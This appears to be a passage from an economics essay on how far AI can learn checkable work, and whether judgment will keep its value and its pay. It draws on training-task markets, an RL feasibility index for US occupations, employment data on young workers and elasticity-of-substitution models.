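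The table leaves out the work of deciding where one part ends and the next begins, and what each part should pass on. The reduction from 8,000 tests to 60 depends on finding parts that don't affect one another.

### Building the missing checks

Karpathy's *Verifiability* uses the history of computing to explain why checks matter. In the 1980s, the best sign that a computer would take over a task was that somebody could specify it as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. Karpathy thinks the best sign now is that somebody can verify the result, because a model can then practise. This is close to Wei's verifier's law, though Karpathy also requires that the model can start each attempt afresh. He adds that creative and strategic tasks lag behind, which by itself would support the view that judgment will keep its value.

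Karpathy (2026) has since suggested, in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, that almost everything can be made checkable to some extent, though some things more easily than others. A group of language models acting as judges might score even writing reasonably well. He also thinks progress on a task depends on whether AI developers care enough about it to train on it, and on what data they include. If so, AI's poor performance on a task does not prove that nobody can check it, since developers may simply not have worked on it.

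Mechanize intends to supply the checks. When Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced the company, they said they would simulate everything people do at work, including long tasks without clear criteria for success. They put the potential market at roughly $18 trillion a year, the total that US workers earn. Each Mechanize training task has a prompt, the time and space to build a complex solution, and a grader or rubric that scores the result.

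Other companies build simulated workplaces. SemiAnalysis describes simulators that copy office programs such as Slack, for messaging, and Salesforce, for tracking customers. Developers can combine these into a longer job and send a message halfway through asking for a change. In a simulated version of the hospital's project, a pharmacist could write in the third week that the program also has to cover newborns. A test of finished code would not measure how well a model handles such a change.

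Existing products can serve as answer keys. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett et al., 2025) proposes "replication training", in which a model is given a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. The hospital's old dose program could be the answer key for a new one, since anyone can run both on the same patient data and compare the doses. To match it, the new program would also have to reproduce the old one's mistakes.

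This method is attractive because it can scale. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes per problem, a person would need around six years of continuous work to do them all. Barnett and colleagues estimate that if developers used as much computing power for reinforcement learning as they use for the earlier stage of training, in which models learn from text, they would need tasks amounting to about 10,000 years of human work. Nobody could write that many by hand, but there is already a great deal of software to draw on. Barnett and colleagues concede that the method trains models to follow precise specifications and that it probably won't produce good managers.

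Rubrics extend checking to work that has no exact answer. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) use automatically generated rubrics to reward models for replicating scientific papers. They note that papers usually leave out details needed to replicate them, so the model has to form and test hypotheses much as it would in open-ended research. This takes checking well beyond routine work, although the original researchers have already chosen the question and shown that it can produce results.

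Good checks are expensive. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (August 2025), Erdil and colleagues predicted that AI developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars for each training task. They assume that a model makes 64 attempts at a task and writes 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text) each time, at a cost of $15 per million tokens. One round of training then costs

64 × 500,000 × $15/1,000,000 = $480

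per task. Using the task five times costs $2,400. A badly designed task would waste most of that money, so they think developers should spend a comparable amount on the design.

That price could still be worth paying for decisions that each customer makes only once, because many customers may face the same decision and an AI developer can spread the cost over everyone who later uses the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 training tasks about choosing medical software cost $3,000 each, and 3,000 hospitals use the resulting model. The total cost is $3 million, or $1,000 per hospital. This is perhaps the best reply to the claim that judgment is safe from automation because its decisions seldom recur.

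The reply works only if what the model learns carries over to hospitals outside the training tasks. Barnett and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models trained by reinforcement learning on a few environments became brittle outside them. They predicted, but did not show, that training across thousands of varied environments would solve this.

It also works only if somebody can grade the decision. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, admit that this is much harder than running tests when the question is whether software does what customers want but cannot fully describe, whether code will be easy to maintain, or whether an engineer has avoided early decisions that cause trouble later. Without such grades, they say, nobody can know whether an AI could work as a fully independent engineer. In a reply to Karpathy, O'Reilly suggested that verification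 might prove harder than training the models. The evidence so far partly supports this caution. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, had language models rate US job tasks for how easily AI could learn them, ease of verification was among the lowest-scoring features.

### Taste as unrecorded knowledge

Suppose a pharmacist distrusts a row of a dose table before she can explain why. She may have seen that dose harm a patient years ago, in which case her judgment comes partly from memory. Somebody could show her hundreds of rows, note which ones she distrusts, and look for what they have in common. Any pattern they found could then be used to test other rows.

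Besiroglu and colleagues want to do this for whole professions. In *Sweatshop data is over* (2025), they argue that experts' tacit knowledge, which people use without putting it into words, has become the bottleneck in AI progress. They want specialists to work full-time for months on tasks that teach a model a job from beginning to end. They don't think a simple scoring program could measure whether an AI would make an effective lawyer, because that depends on things like sound arguments and winning in court. They propose a more realistic simulation instead.

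Karpathy takes a similar view of taste in programming. He finds that AI systems often write bloated, awkward code that works, and he suspects that their training includes no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one. He sees no fundamental obstacle to adding a good one. Yet he also says that taste and understanding are becoming scarcer. The two views are compatible if the scarcity lasts only until developers find a good reward. For the period before that, he agrees with those who expect people with taste to be in demand.

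Some of what looks like taste is a decision that no one has made yet. If a hospital has never decided how many false alarms its nurses should tolerate to prevent one overdose, records of past cases can't settle the question. Interviewing an expert can bring out what she knows, but someone with the authority to make this decision still has to make it.

### The interests of the sellers

Mechanize sells training tasks, so its founders benefit if AI developers believe that good enough tasks can teach a model a whole job. They benefit more directly if developers follow their advice to spend more on each task. Even their admissions about what is hard to grade, which seem to go against their interest, give developers a reason to hire a specialist company. Mercor (2025), which sells experts' help with training AI, likewise says that developers will need people to create evaluations as long as people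 can do tasks that AI agents cannot.

Buyers have taken the idea seriously. According to Barber and Denain, the news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. But discussing a purchase is weak evidence that the product works, and even weaker evidence that it works for tasks without clear criteria for success. If the sellers are right, people will also be well paid to decide what a good result looks like, at least until models have learned enough from them.

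### When every part passes and the whole is wrong

Suppose the hospital's team divides the dose program by drug, so that one part computes vancomycin doses and another computes gentamicin doses. Every dose matches the agreed table, and both parts pass all their tests. Then a patient needs both drugs, which are more likely to harm the kidneys together than either is alone. The program recommends the full dose of each without a warning, because no part of it checks whether a patient is getting both.

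The programmers carried out their tasks correctly, but treating the drugs as separate was a mistake. It seemed natural because the dose table lists them separately. A team that divided the work by patient might have noticed the problem, but it would have had to repeat each drug's rules in several places. No test of a single part could have shown which division was better.

Karpathy describes a real case of this kind. He had an AI agent work on MenuGen, an app that makes pictures of the dishes on a restaurant menu. Users signed in with a Google account and bought credits through the payment company Stripe. The agent assigned purchases to users by matching their Google and Stripe email addresses. Signing in, paying and comparing addresses could each have passed its own test, but users whose two addresses differed might never receive the credits they paid for. Karpathy's solution was to give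 every user a permanent identifier, which is a decision about the whole system.

Economists who treat a job as a list of tasks make a similar assumption. *GATE* (2025), a growth model from Epoch AI, represents work as a fixed set of tasks that machines gradually take over. Epoch AI acknowledges that real tasks may depend on one another in more complicated ways, and that new tasks could appear as automation continues.

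A defender of the argument can reply that somebody should also test the whole. A single test customer with two email addresses would have exposed the fault in MenuGen within seconds. The hospital could run its dose program on last year's patients and compare the results with the doses that doctors actually gave. If doctors lowered the doses for patients on both drugs, the comparison would reveal it. Even if only one patient in 1,000 receives both drugs, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The hospital can then add the case to its permanent tests so that the next team doesn't have to rediscover it.

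This reply works when somebody already knows the right answer for the whole. Otherwise, running the program on a patient who takes both drugs shows no error, because each dose agrees with the table. Comparing the program with doctors' past choices helps only if the doctors noticed the danger, and somebody has to sort through the many harmless differences. Working out the answers in advance is hardly practical, because 100 drugs make 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible sets of three. The remaining option is to see how patients fare, which is the slow and expensive kind of check that splitting the job was supposed to avoid.

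How much this weakens the argument depends on how often people have to divide work in a new way. A company building its tenth dose program can reuse the division that worked before and a long list of past failures. Much paid work is repetitive like this, and there the argument seems strong. In a new kind of project, deciding how to divide the work might take only one day out of 1,000 hours, so it would still be true that judgment takes little time. But a mistake that day can spoil all the rest of the work, and neither the hours spent on the decision nor the pay for them would reflect how much depended on it.

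## How much paid work is checkable, and how it is paid

The share of the wage bill that goes to checkable work depends on three numbers for each task: the hours people spend on it (h), their hourly pay (w), and the fraction of the work that somebody can check (v). This share is the sum of h × w × v over all tasks, divided by the sum of h × w. In the finer breakdown of the dose program, checkable work accounted for 90% of the hours and 81% of the pay if the dose rules, which a machine can only partly check, count as half checkable.

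Economists have scores for individual tasks and pay for whole jobs, but they seldom know how many hours workers spend on each task or how much of their pay is for it. They also have long-running records of how many jobs require decisions.

### Scoring the tasks in American jobs

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink estimate something close to v. They took 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations from O*NET, a jobs database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. They then asked a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, how feasible it would be to use reinforcement learning to train an AI system on each task. They call the result the RL Feasibility Index.

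The model first classifies each task by whether it needs a physical body. Tasks that need one, 43.9% of those with a valid score, score zero and get no further ratings. The model rates each remaining task, which people can do mainly on a computer, from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions.

| Dimension | What a high score means | Average for digital tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can settle whether the result is right | 5.2 |
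| Simulability | Developers can copy the work setting cheaply in software | 5.6 |
| Observability | The necessary information is available in digital form | 5.8 |
| Variability | Each instance of the task is much like the last | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | The task takes few decisions in a row | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Signals about performance come often and apply to single steps | 5.9 |
| Tool access | Software can do the task through text commands | 6.6 |
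| Output | The task leaves a concrete product that a grader can inspect | 6.6 |

All eight count equally. If S is the average of a task's eight scores, its index is

(S − 1)/9 × 100,

so a task with the lowest score on everything gets 0 and a task with the highest gets 100. Digital tasks average 52. An occupation's index is the average over its tasks, with more weight on those that workers rate as important. Data entry keyers come first with 76, closely followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks. Dishwashers, stonemasons and 45 other occupations score zero.

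Verification has the second-lowest average, after variability. A verification score of 1 means that only a few experts could judge the work, that they would disagree, and that there is nothing to inspect. Digital tasks vary widely on this measure. At least a quarter score 3 or lower, and at least a quarter score 7 or higher. Many fall in between, where a grader would probably need a rubric. The instructions told the model to allow for methods that might become available within five years, including rubrics and AI judges, so the scores describe what people may soon be able to check, which could be much more than they check now.

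Verification is only one of the eight scores in the index, so a task can score high overall even if it is hard to check. A task with 1 for verification and 10 for everything else would get 87.5, more than any occupation scores, even though nobody could tell whether the work was good. Such tasks hardly occur in practice because the scores tend to rise and fall together. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the eight scores that captures the most variation, and it captured 69%. The weights they report imply a correlation of about 0.94 between verification and this combination (0.40 × √5.52), so the index is probably a fair stand-in for verification among digital tasks. But the model gave all eight scores in one answer, after reasoning about the task as a whole. An early impression that a task was hard could have lowered all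 its scores, making the qualities they measure look more closely related than they are.

The index does not measure checkability for physical tasks. Anyone can see whether a plate is clean, and a spirit level shows whether a concrete floor is flat, yet dishwashers and concrete finishers score zero. Those scores are reasonable for an index of what AI can learn inside a computer, but it would be a mistake to count these tasks as hard to check.

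The ranking of occupations depends little on which language model does the scoring. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the scoring with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, the correlations between the three sets of occupation scores were all above 0.96. The level of the scores is less certain, since GLM-5.3 gave digital tasks an average of almost 60 instead of 52. Models trained on much of the same text may also make the same mistakes about what a job involves. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink say that a natural next step is to compare the index with actual automation.

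### Checkability and pay

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink then matched the occupation scores to 94.5 million job records from November 2025. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, had compiled the records from public professional profiles. The average index rises from 34.2 in the lowest-paid tenth of positions to 42.7 in the eighth tenth, then falls to 39.0 in the highest-paid tenth. By seniority, it rises from 37.0 at entry level to 42.9 in the middle ranks, then falls to 34.2 for executives.

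Differences in the amount of physical work could alone produce the pattern by pay, in which case it would not show whose work is hard to check. Taken at face value, the pattern gives some support to both sides. Well-paid work is more open to training than badly paid work, as people who expect AI to take over most paid work would predict, but the index falls at the very top, where one would expect the most judgment. Suppose, however, that digital tasks averaged 52 in every pay group. The index would then be 34.2, 42.7 and 39.0 if physical tasks made up 34% of the work in the lowest-paid tenth, 18% in the eighth and 25% in the highest. Those shares are plausible, since the highest-paid tenth includes surgeons.

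Executives do little physical work, so their low score needs another explanation. Their results may really be hard to check, or the instructions may have produced the low score. The model was instructed to take account of the stakes, expertise and autonomy that an occupation implies, so that drafting a letter would get a different score for a chief executive than for a legal secretary. This is reasonable because the same words can describe very different work. But it allows the model's general assumptions about senior jobs to affect the scores, and the comparison with seniority should be testing those assumptions, among other things.

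Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also compared occupations of similar seniority and found no clear link between the index and salary. Doubling the salary goes with an index about 1.7 points lower, but the data are compatible with anything from about 5 points lower to 2 points higher. When they compared occupations only within the same broad group, such as office work or construction, higher-paid occupations scored higher, but this result was not statistically significant either. Because these comparisons hold seniority constant, they would not show whether people earn more as they rise to jobs that are harder to check.

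Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's comparison of the RL index with an older index provides somewhat better evidence that hard-to-check work pays more. The older index, by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), estimates where a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Forty-eight occupations score above the median on the older index and below the median on the RL index. People in these occupations earn $122,970 on average, compared with $93,783 for everyone in the records. But chief executives hold almost half of the positions in this group and probably account for much of the difference. The group also includes microbiologists, whose RL score is low partly because laboratory work is physical. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink left out physical tasks, the group consisted mostly of researchers, engineers and writers, whose work a model can speed up even though its output is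 hard to verify or the setting is hard to simulate. That version would be more useful for comparing pay, but they report average salaries only for the version that includes physical tasks.

How an index's scores vary with pay can also depend on how researchers build the index. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven language models estimate how much time AI could save on a similar list of tasks. The estimated exposure moved toward better-paid occupations when they gave the models news and research about current AI systems, and also when they adjusted the scores to match how people actually use the AI model Claude. Exposure to AI is different from checkability, but the RL index also relies on the opinions of language models and could be just as sensitive to such choices.

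A more basic difficulty is that employers set pay for jobs, whereas checkability is a property of tasks. The hospital's pharmacist earns the same for an hour of looking up published doses as for an hour of deciding which risks matter most, so we cannot tell from her pay which hour is worth more to the hospital. The job records also assign the same index to everyone in an occupation. A junior accountant who reconciles bank statements all day scores the same as a senior one who advises clients on a merger, although a study of judgment and pay should detect exactly that difference. The importance ratings do not solve this problem, since an important task may take only ten minutes a week.

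A more direct test would compare pay with the verification score alone. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compare pay only with the whole index, but they have published their task scores. A researcher could average the verification scores of the digital tasks in each occupation, then check whether occupations with low averages pay more than others that require the same education and experience and involve as much physical work. If they did not, it would be hard to argue that employers already pay extra for work that is difficult to check. If they did, the extra pay might still reward something else, such as taking the blame when things go wrong.

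### Tasks without an objective measure of success

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025, first circulated in 2024) estimates how much the economy might lose because some tasks have no good measure of success. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem to forecast how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years. The gain is the share of the economy made up of tasks that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving in those tasks. If AI cut costs by 14% in tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity would rise by 0.7%.

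His first estimate is a gain of at most 0.66% over the whole ten years. He argues that even this may be too high, because the early evidence on savings comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In hard tasks, the right decision depends on many details of the situation, and AI has no objective measure of success to learn from. Allowing for such tasks reduces the estimate to less than 0.53%.

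These two figures put rough limits on how much he expected from each type of task. Let k be the share of the original 0.66% that came from hard tasks, and r the fraction of that saving which AI achieves in the end. If smaller savings on hard tasks explain the whole reduction, then

1 − k(1 − r) = 0.53/0.66,

which makes k(1 − r) about 0.2. If AI saved nothing on hard tasks, they would account for about 20% of the original estimate. If it saved half as much as he first assumed, they would account for about 40%. Easy tasks therefore make up most of the original gain unless AI achieves more than about 60% of the assumed savings on hard ones. This applies only to the tasks that he expected AI to affect within ten years. It does not tell us what share of all paid work has an objective measure of success.

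His definition of a hard task combines dependence on the details of a situation with the lack of an objective measure of success, but a task can have one without the other. Only the lack of a measure matters for whether work can be checked. The right vancomycin dose depends on many details about the patient, but a blood test shows objectively whether the drug reached its target level. Judging a report's title takes little knowledge of the situation, but nobody has an objective measure of a good title. A model can learn tasks like dosing from results if it has data on enough patients, but more data about titles would not settle what makes one good.

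Nobody can yet say whether the forecast was right, because most of the ten years it covers are still to come. The lower figure assumes that the lack of an objective measure is a fixed property of a task. That was reasonable in 2024 but is less so now, because developers have begun to use rubrics to reward models on work that has no exact answer, as in training them to replicate scientific papers. Models have also improved on tasks far more varied than those in the early studies. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) cite a test by Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) in which AI systems matched or beat professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks. This result does not show that costs have fallen, because firms may have to pay people to check the output, and the test could include only work that somebody was able to grade.

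The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could matter, such as faster research. If that is right, his estimate of the total effect is too low. The objection would not change the part of his argument that bears on checkability, which is that AI learns less from work without a measure of success.

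### Pay for decisions before AI

Employers began paying more people to make decisions long before language models existed. In *The Growing Importance of Decision-Making on the Job*, the economist David Deming calculated that the share of US jobs requiring workers to make decisions rose from 6% in 1960 to 34% in 2018. Nearly half of the rise came after 2007, according to *The Increasing Earnings of Workers Who Can Make Good Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. As machines took over tasks that people could script in advance, the remaining jobs were more open-ended.

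Deming (2021), in *The Growing Importance of Decision-Making on the Job*, found that the growth of earnings over a career more than doubled between 1960 and 2017, and that the age of peak earnings rose from the late thirties to the mid-fifties. He attributes a substantial share of this shift to the growth of occupations that involve many decisions. He argues that workers have to predict the results of actions in uncertain situations, and that their predictions improve as they see how similar decisions turned out. This learning takes longer when cases vary a great deal, so earnings keep rising later in life. Consistent with this explanation, surveys that followed three generations of workers show that wage growth over a career has increased in decision-heavy occupations, especially for highly skilled workers.

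This is probably the best historical evidence that employers pay for judgment, but it is weaker evidence about work that is hard to check. A buyer for a clothing chain, for example, constantly decides what to stock, and the firm can easily check those decisions within a season by counting what sold. Deming's figure also counts whole jobs, so a job that requires decisions counts in full even if its holder spends most of the week on routine work. The true figure presumably lies between Deming's and the lower one that comes from counting only the hours people spend choosing goals.

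According to Axios' *Automation puts a premium on decision-making jobs* (2021), management and related occupations receive 32% of all wages, more than twice their share in 1960. Their share could have grown because there are more managers, because each manager earns more, or both. The 32% of wages and the 34% of jobs cover different groups of occupations, so comparing them does not show that decision-makers earn slightly less than average.

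Deming's explanation also gives some support to the view that machines will learn judgment. If experienced workers earn more because they have seen the results of many similar decisions, an AI system with records of far more decisions might acquire the same skill. Agrawal and his co-authors would classify much of this skill as prediction, which they expect AI to make cheap. The premium that experience earned up to 2018 may therefore not last if AI can also learn from past cases.

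Pay that depends on measured output, such as a piece rate or a sales commission, is another sign from before AI that employers could check the work. But the share of workers on such pay would be a poor estimate of how much work is checkable. Many people whose output is easy to check earn a salary, such as payroll clerks, whose wrong payslips soon bring complaints. Others, such as the hospital's pharmacist, earn a salary because a bonus for countable work would distract them from the rest. For both reasons the share would understate how much work employers can check, and it could be small even if most work were checkable. The share could also overstate it, because some bonuses depend on a manager's opinion, and a commission rewards the number of sales without showing whether the salesman was honest with his customers.

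### Young workers and the price of experience

If AI takes over checkable tasks and leaves judgment to people, firms should want fewer beginners, who do more of the checkable tasks, and at least as many experienced workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for this pattern in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their August 2026 update tracks 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month through June 2026 and divides occupations into five groups by how much of their work language models could speed up.

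Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore say that young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers. The number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%, and total employment in the sample also rose.

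Firms mostly brought this about by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. This makes the contrast with older workers harder to interpret, because a hiring freeze without layoffs affects young people most whatever its cause, since more of them are looking for a first job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that firms cut the hiring of young people in exposed jobs by more than such a freeze would explain, and did not do the same to other groups.

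Two further results fit the idea that AI replaces checkable work in particular. Young workers lost ground in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, but not in the same way in occupations where people use it to help with tasks. In the second group, employment grew slightly faster for workers over 40. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that entry-level jobs grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Jobs for experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge. The researchers suggest that AI may be automating the checkable tasks that used to justify hiring beginners, while making experienced staff more productive.

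Economists at Google have instead blamed interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022 (Fortune, 2026). Google sells AI, so its economists have a reason to look for a cause other than AI, but the suggestion is sensible. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested it by controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. For young workers, the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI hardly changed, moving from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The measure of sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. The gap has also kept widening since rates peaked, which is stronger evidence against the interest-rate explanation.

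Lambert and Schindler (2026) attribute much of the pattern to remote work, which may make firms less willing to hire beginners. In data from professional profiles and job advertisements, they found that the link between AI exposure and employment weakened considerably when they adjusted for remote work. In the payroll data, the same adjustment reduces the gap only to 15.2 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the different data sources explain the disagreement, but this does not establish which source represents the economy better.

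Education is a more serious problem for Brynjolfsson and colleagues. When they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap falls from about 18 points to 9. In a second sample, it falls from 19 to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. The link between codified knowledge and slow entry-level growth also loses significance, although the link between tacit knowledge and the growth of experienced jobs remains. Something other than AI, such as the disruption of their studies during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. But if AI replaces what people learn in college, adjusting for education removes part of the effect they are trying to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range.

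Part of the decline also began before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Young workers in the most exposed jobs gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed during the first months of the pandemic, and have lost about 30 since. Roughly 13 of those 30 points only reversed the earlier gain, and most of that reversal had happened by November 2022. The other 17 or so came later.

The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, which is national. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed young workers was 2.2 points in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero, and 13.2 points in the payroll sample. The payroll sample contains mostly larger firms and has a larger share of workers in exposed occupations than the country as a whole. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite government records that show a similar pattern, and SIEPR, a Stanford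 institute for economic policy, reports that other researchers have found less hiring of exposed young workers in both the US and the UK from 2022. Young people in exposed jobs have probably fallen behind, but it is uncertain how far, and how much of this is due to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say in their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that the data cannot establish the cause.

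Even if AI is the cause, checkability may not be the reason. The payroll study's main measure of exposure is the index by Eloundou and colleagues, which is based on time saved. Its correlation with the RL index is 0.91 across all tasks, mostly because both give low scores to physical work, but only 0.38 among digital tasks. Young office workers might be losing ground because language models write quickly, whether or not anybody can check what they write. The RL index is also higher for mid-level jobs than for entry-level ones, so by itself it would have predicted losses among mid-career workers, whose employment has held up. That mismatch may arise only because the index gives everyone in an occupation the same score.

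Pay would be the most direct evidence on the value of experience, and so far it has changed little. Trends in base salary hardly differ by age or exposure to AI. Among new recruits to exposed jobs, starting pay rose slightly faster for older people, as one would expect if experience were becoming more valuable. But among people who stayed with the same firm, base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, and not only for the young. Salaries adjust slowly, so it may be too early to see an effect. How much they eventually change will depend partly on how easily firms can replace experienced people with something else (the elasticity of substitution). The payroll study also leaves out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which are largest in the well-paid jobs most exposed to AI, so firms could already be paying more for experience in those forms.

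## When cheap execution makes judgment more valuable

Whether people with good judgment gain from cheap execution depends partly on how easily firms can replace judgment with more execution. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, s. A hospital that can have a hundred dosing programs written for the price of one still needs somebody to decide what the program should do, so s is low. A clothing retailer that cannot choose between ten page designs for its website can build all ten and keep the one that sells best, so execution replaces much of the judgment and s is high.

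These two cases differ mainly in how long a check takes. The website's operators learn within days which design sells best, while the hospital might wait years to learn which dosing rule is best for patients. So s seems likely to be lowest where results are slow or expensive to check, which would support the first position, but this is inferred from examples rather than measured.

### How scarcity becomes a share of income

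Let J be the amount of judgment in use and E the amount of execution. Economists often write output as

Y = (aJ^r + (1 − a)E^r)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s.

The weight a is judgment's share of income when J and E are equal. If employers compete for both inputs, each unit earns what the last unit adds to output. For judgment this is the derivative of Y with respect to J:

pay per unit of judgment = aJ^(r−1) × Y^(1−r).

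Multiplying by J gives the total income of judgment, and dividing by Y gives its share:

share = aJ^r/(aJ^r + (1 − a)E^r) = a/(a + (1 − a)(E/J)^r).

If s is below 1, r is negative, so as execution becomes more plentiful, (E/J)^r shrinks and judgment's share rises. If s is above 1, the share falls. If s is exactly 1, the share stays at a, as in the formula Catalini and colleagues use.

Suppose that a is 0.2 and J is 1, and that AI raises E from 1 to 10. Before the change, output is 1, a unit of judgment earns 0.20 and a unit of execution earns 0.80. Afterwards, all three depend on s.

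| After execution rises tenfold | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 3.6 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Judgment's share of income | 71% | 20% | 7% |
| Pay per unit of judgment | 2.55 | 1.26 | 0.55 |
| Pay per unit of execution | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Judgment ends up with most of the value only in the first column, but its pay rises in all three. Even at s = 2, its pay nearly triples while its share of the value falls by almost two thirds. So "judgment will be better paid" is a weaker claim than "most of the value will lie in judgment". The weaker claim can be true at any s, unless the two inputs are perfect substitutes, while the stronger one requires s below 1.

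Both claims also hold only if judgment stays scarce. In this formula, pay per unit of judgment rises only if execution grows faster than judgment. If J rises tenfold along with E, the ratio E/J returns to 1, so judgment's share returns to 20% and its pay to 0.20, whatever the value of s. If J only doubles while E is 10, then at s = 0.5 judgment's share falls from 71% to 56% and its pay from 2.55 to 1.54.

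### What is known about the elasticity

There seems to be no estimate of s between judgment and execution. To make one, a researcher would use the fact that, in the formula, the pay of judgment relative to execution is

(a/(1 − a)) × (E/J)^(1/s).

If execution grew by 1% relative to judgment and the relative pay of judgment rose by 2%, s would be 0.5. But employers do not record how many hours of each they buy or what they pay for each. We can't infer s from the growth in managers' share of wages since 1960 either. That share could have grown because s is below 1 and machines made execution plentiful, or because products became more complicated and a went up.

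Existing estimates compare broader inputs, such as capital and labour across a whole economy. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an economy in which AI capital partly replaces workers. In the model, AI lowers wages only if the elasticity of substitution between AI capital and workers is above a threshold that lies outside the range of existing estimates. Below the threshold, wages can rise while labour's share of income falls, because output grows faster than wages. The column for s = 2 shows the same combination. These estimates help predict how AI will affect labour in general, but they don't separate judgment, such as the pharmacist's decisions, from execution, such as typing.

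Machines may also take over some of the work that counts as judgment, which the example rules out by holding *a* fixed. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models what happens as machines become able to do more and more tasks, assuming an elasticity of 0.5 between capital and labour and equal amounts of each. At first workers receive almost all the gains. Then the total wage bill peaks and declines, and by the time half of all tasks are automated, capital and labour earn the same. A low elasticity therefore protects the scarce input only as long as machines cannot supply it.

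The value of s also depends on whether one measures it within a firm or across the whole economy. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), each firm has to complete every step of its work and can't make up for a missing step by doing more of another, so s is 0 within a firm. The economy as a whole is more flexible, because some firms use AI better than others. When people who check AI output become cheaper relative to people who work by hand, using AI becomes profitable for more firms, and the economy uses more checkers even though no firm has changed its own mix. Demirer and colleagues assume that s is still below 1 for the whole economy but do not estimate it.

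### When the qualities of tasks multiply

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) makes an argument about single jobs that does not require an economy-wide s. It builds on Michael Kremer's O-ring model, in which one failed step ruins the whole product, much as a faulty seal (the O-ring) destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The paper applies this idea to one worker who does several tasks. The model multiplies the qualities of the tasks together, and when a machine takes over a task, the worker spends the time saved on the remaining ones.

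Suppose a pharmacist has six hours a day for three tasks: writing dose rules, coding them and judging the results. Each hour she spends on a task adds one unit to its quality, and output is the product of the three qualities. Working alone, she spends two hours on each task, and output is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If a machine does the coding at quality m, she can spend three hours on each of the other two, and output is m × 3 × 3 = 9m. Output rises as long as m is above 8/9, which is less than half her own coding quality of 2. The table shows what happens as machines of the same quality take over more of the job.

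| Tasks automated | Her hours on each remaining task | Output if m = 1 | Output if m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| One | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| Two | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| All three | – | 1 | 8 |

If the machines have quality 1, the hospital does best to automate only one task. If they have quality 2, it should automate two. Output is then 24 with the pharmacist, compared with 8 if machines did everything, so she adds 16. Before automation she added 8. Ignoring the cost of the machines, the most the hospital could afford to pay her has therefore roughly doubled, which is how pay can rise under partial automation. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another in this way, indices that add up the exposed tasks in a job will overstate how many workers AI displaces.

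The result depends heavily on whether extra time improves her work. If she can write her best dose rules in two hours and judge the results as well as she can in another two, the hours she saves add nothing. Output after automating the coding is then m × 2 × 2 = 4m, which is an improvement only if the machine codes better than she did. The hospital would also have a reason to employer her for four hours instead of six. The model therefore best fits open-ended work, where more attention keeps improving the result. Judgment is often like that, but not always. A manager choosing between two good options may gain little from another week of thought.

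The model doesn't require the remaining tasks to involve judgment. If machines could write the rules, code them and judge the results, but people still had to deliver the drugs, delivery would be the bottleneck and its value would rise in the same way.

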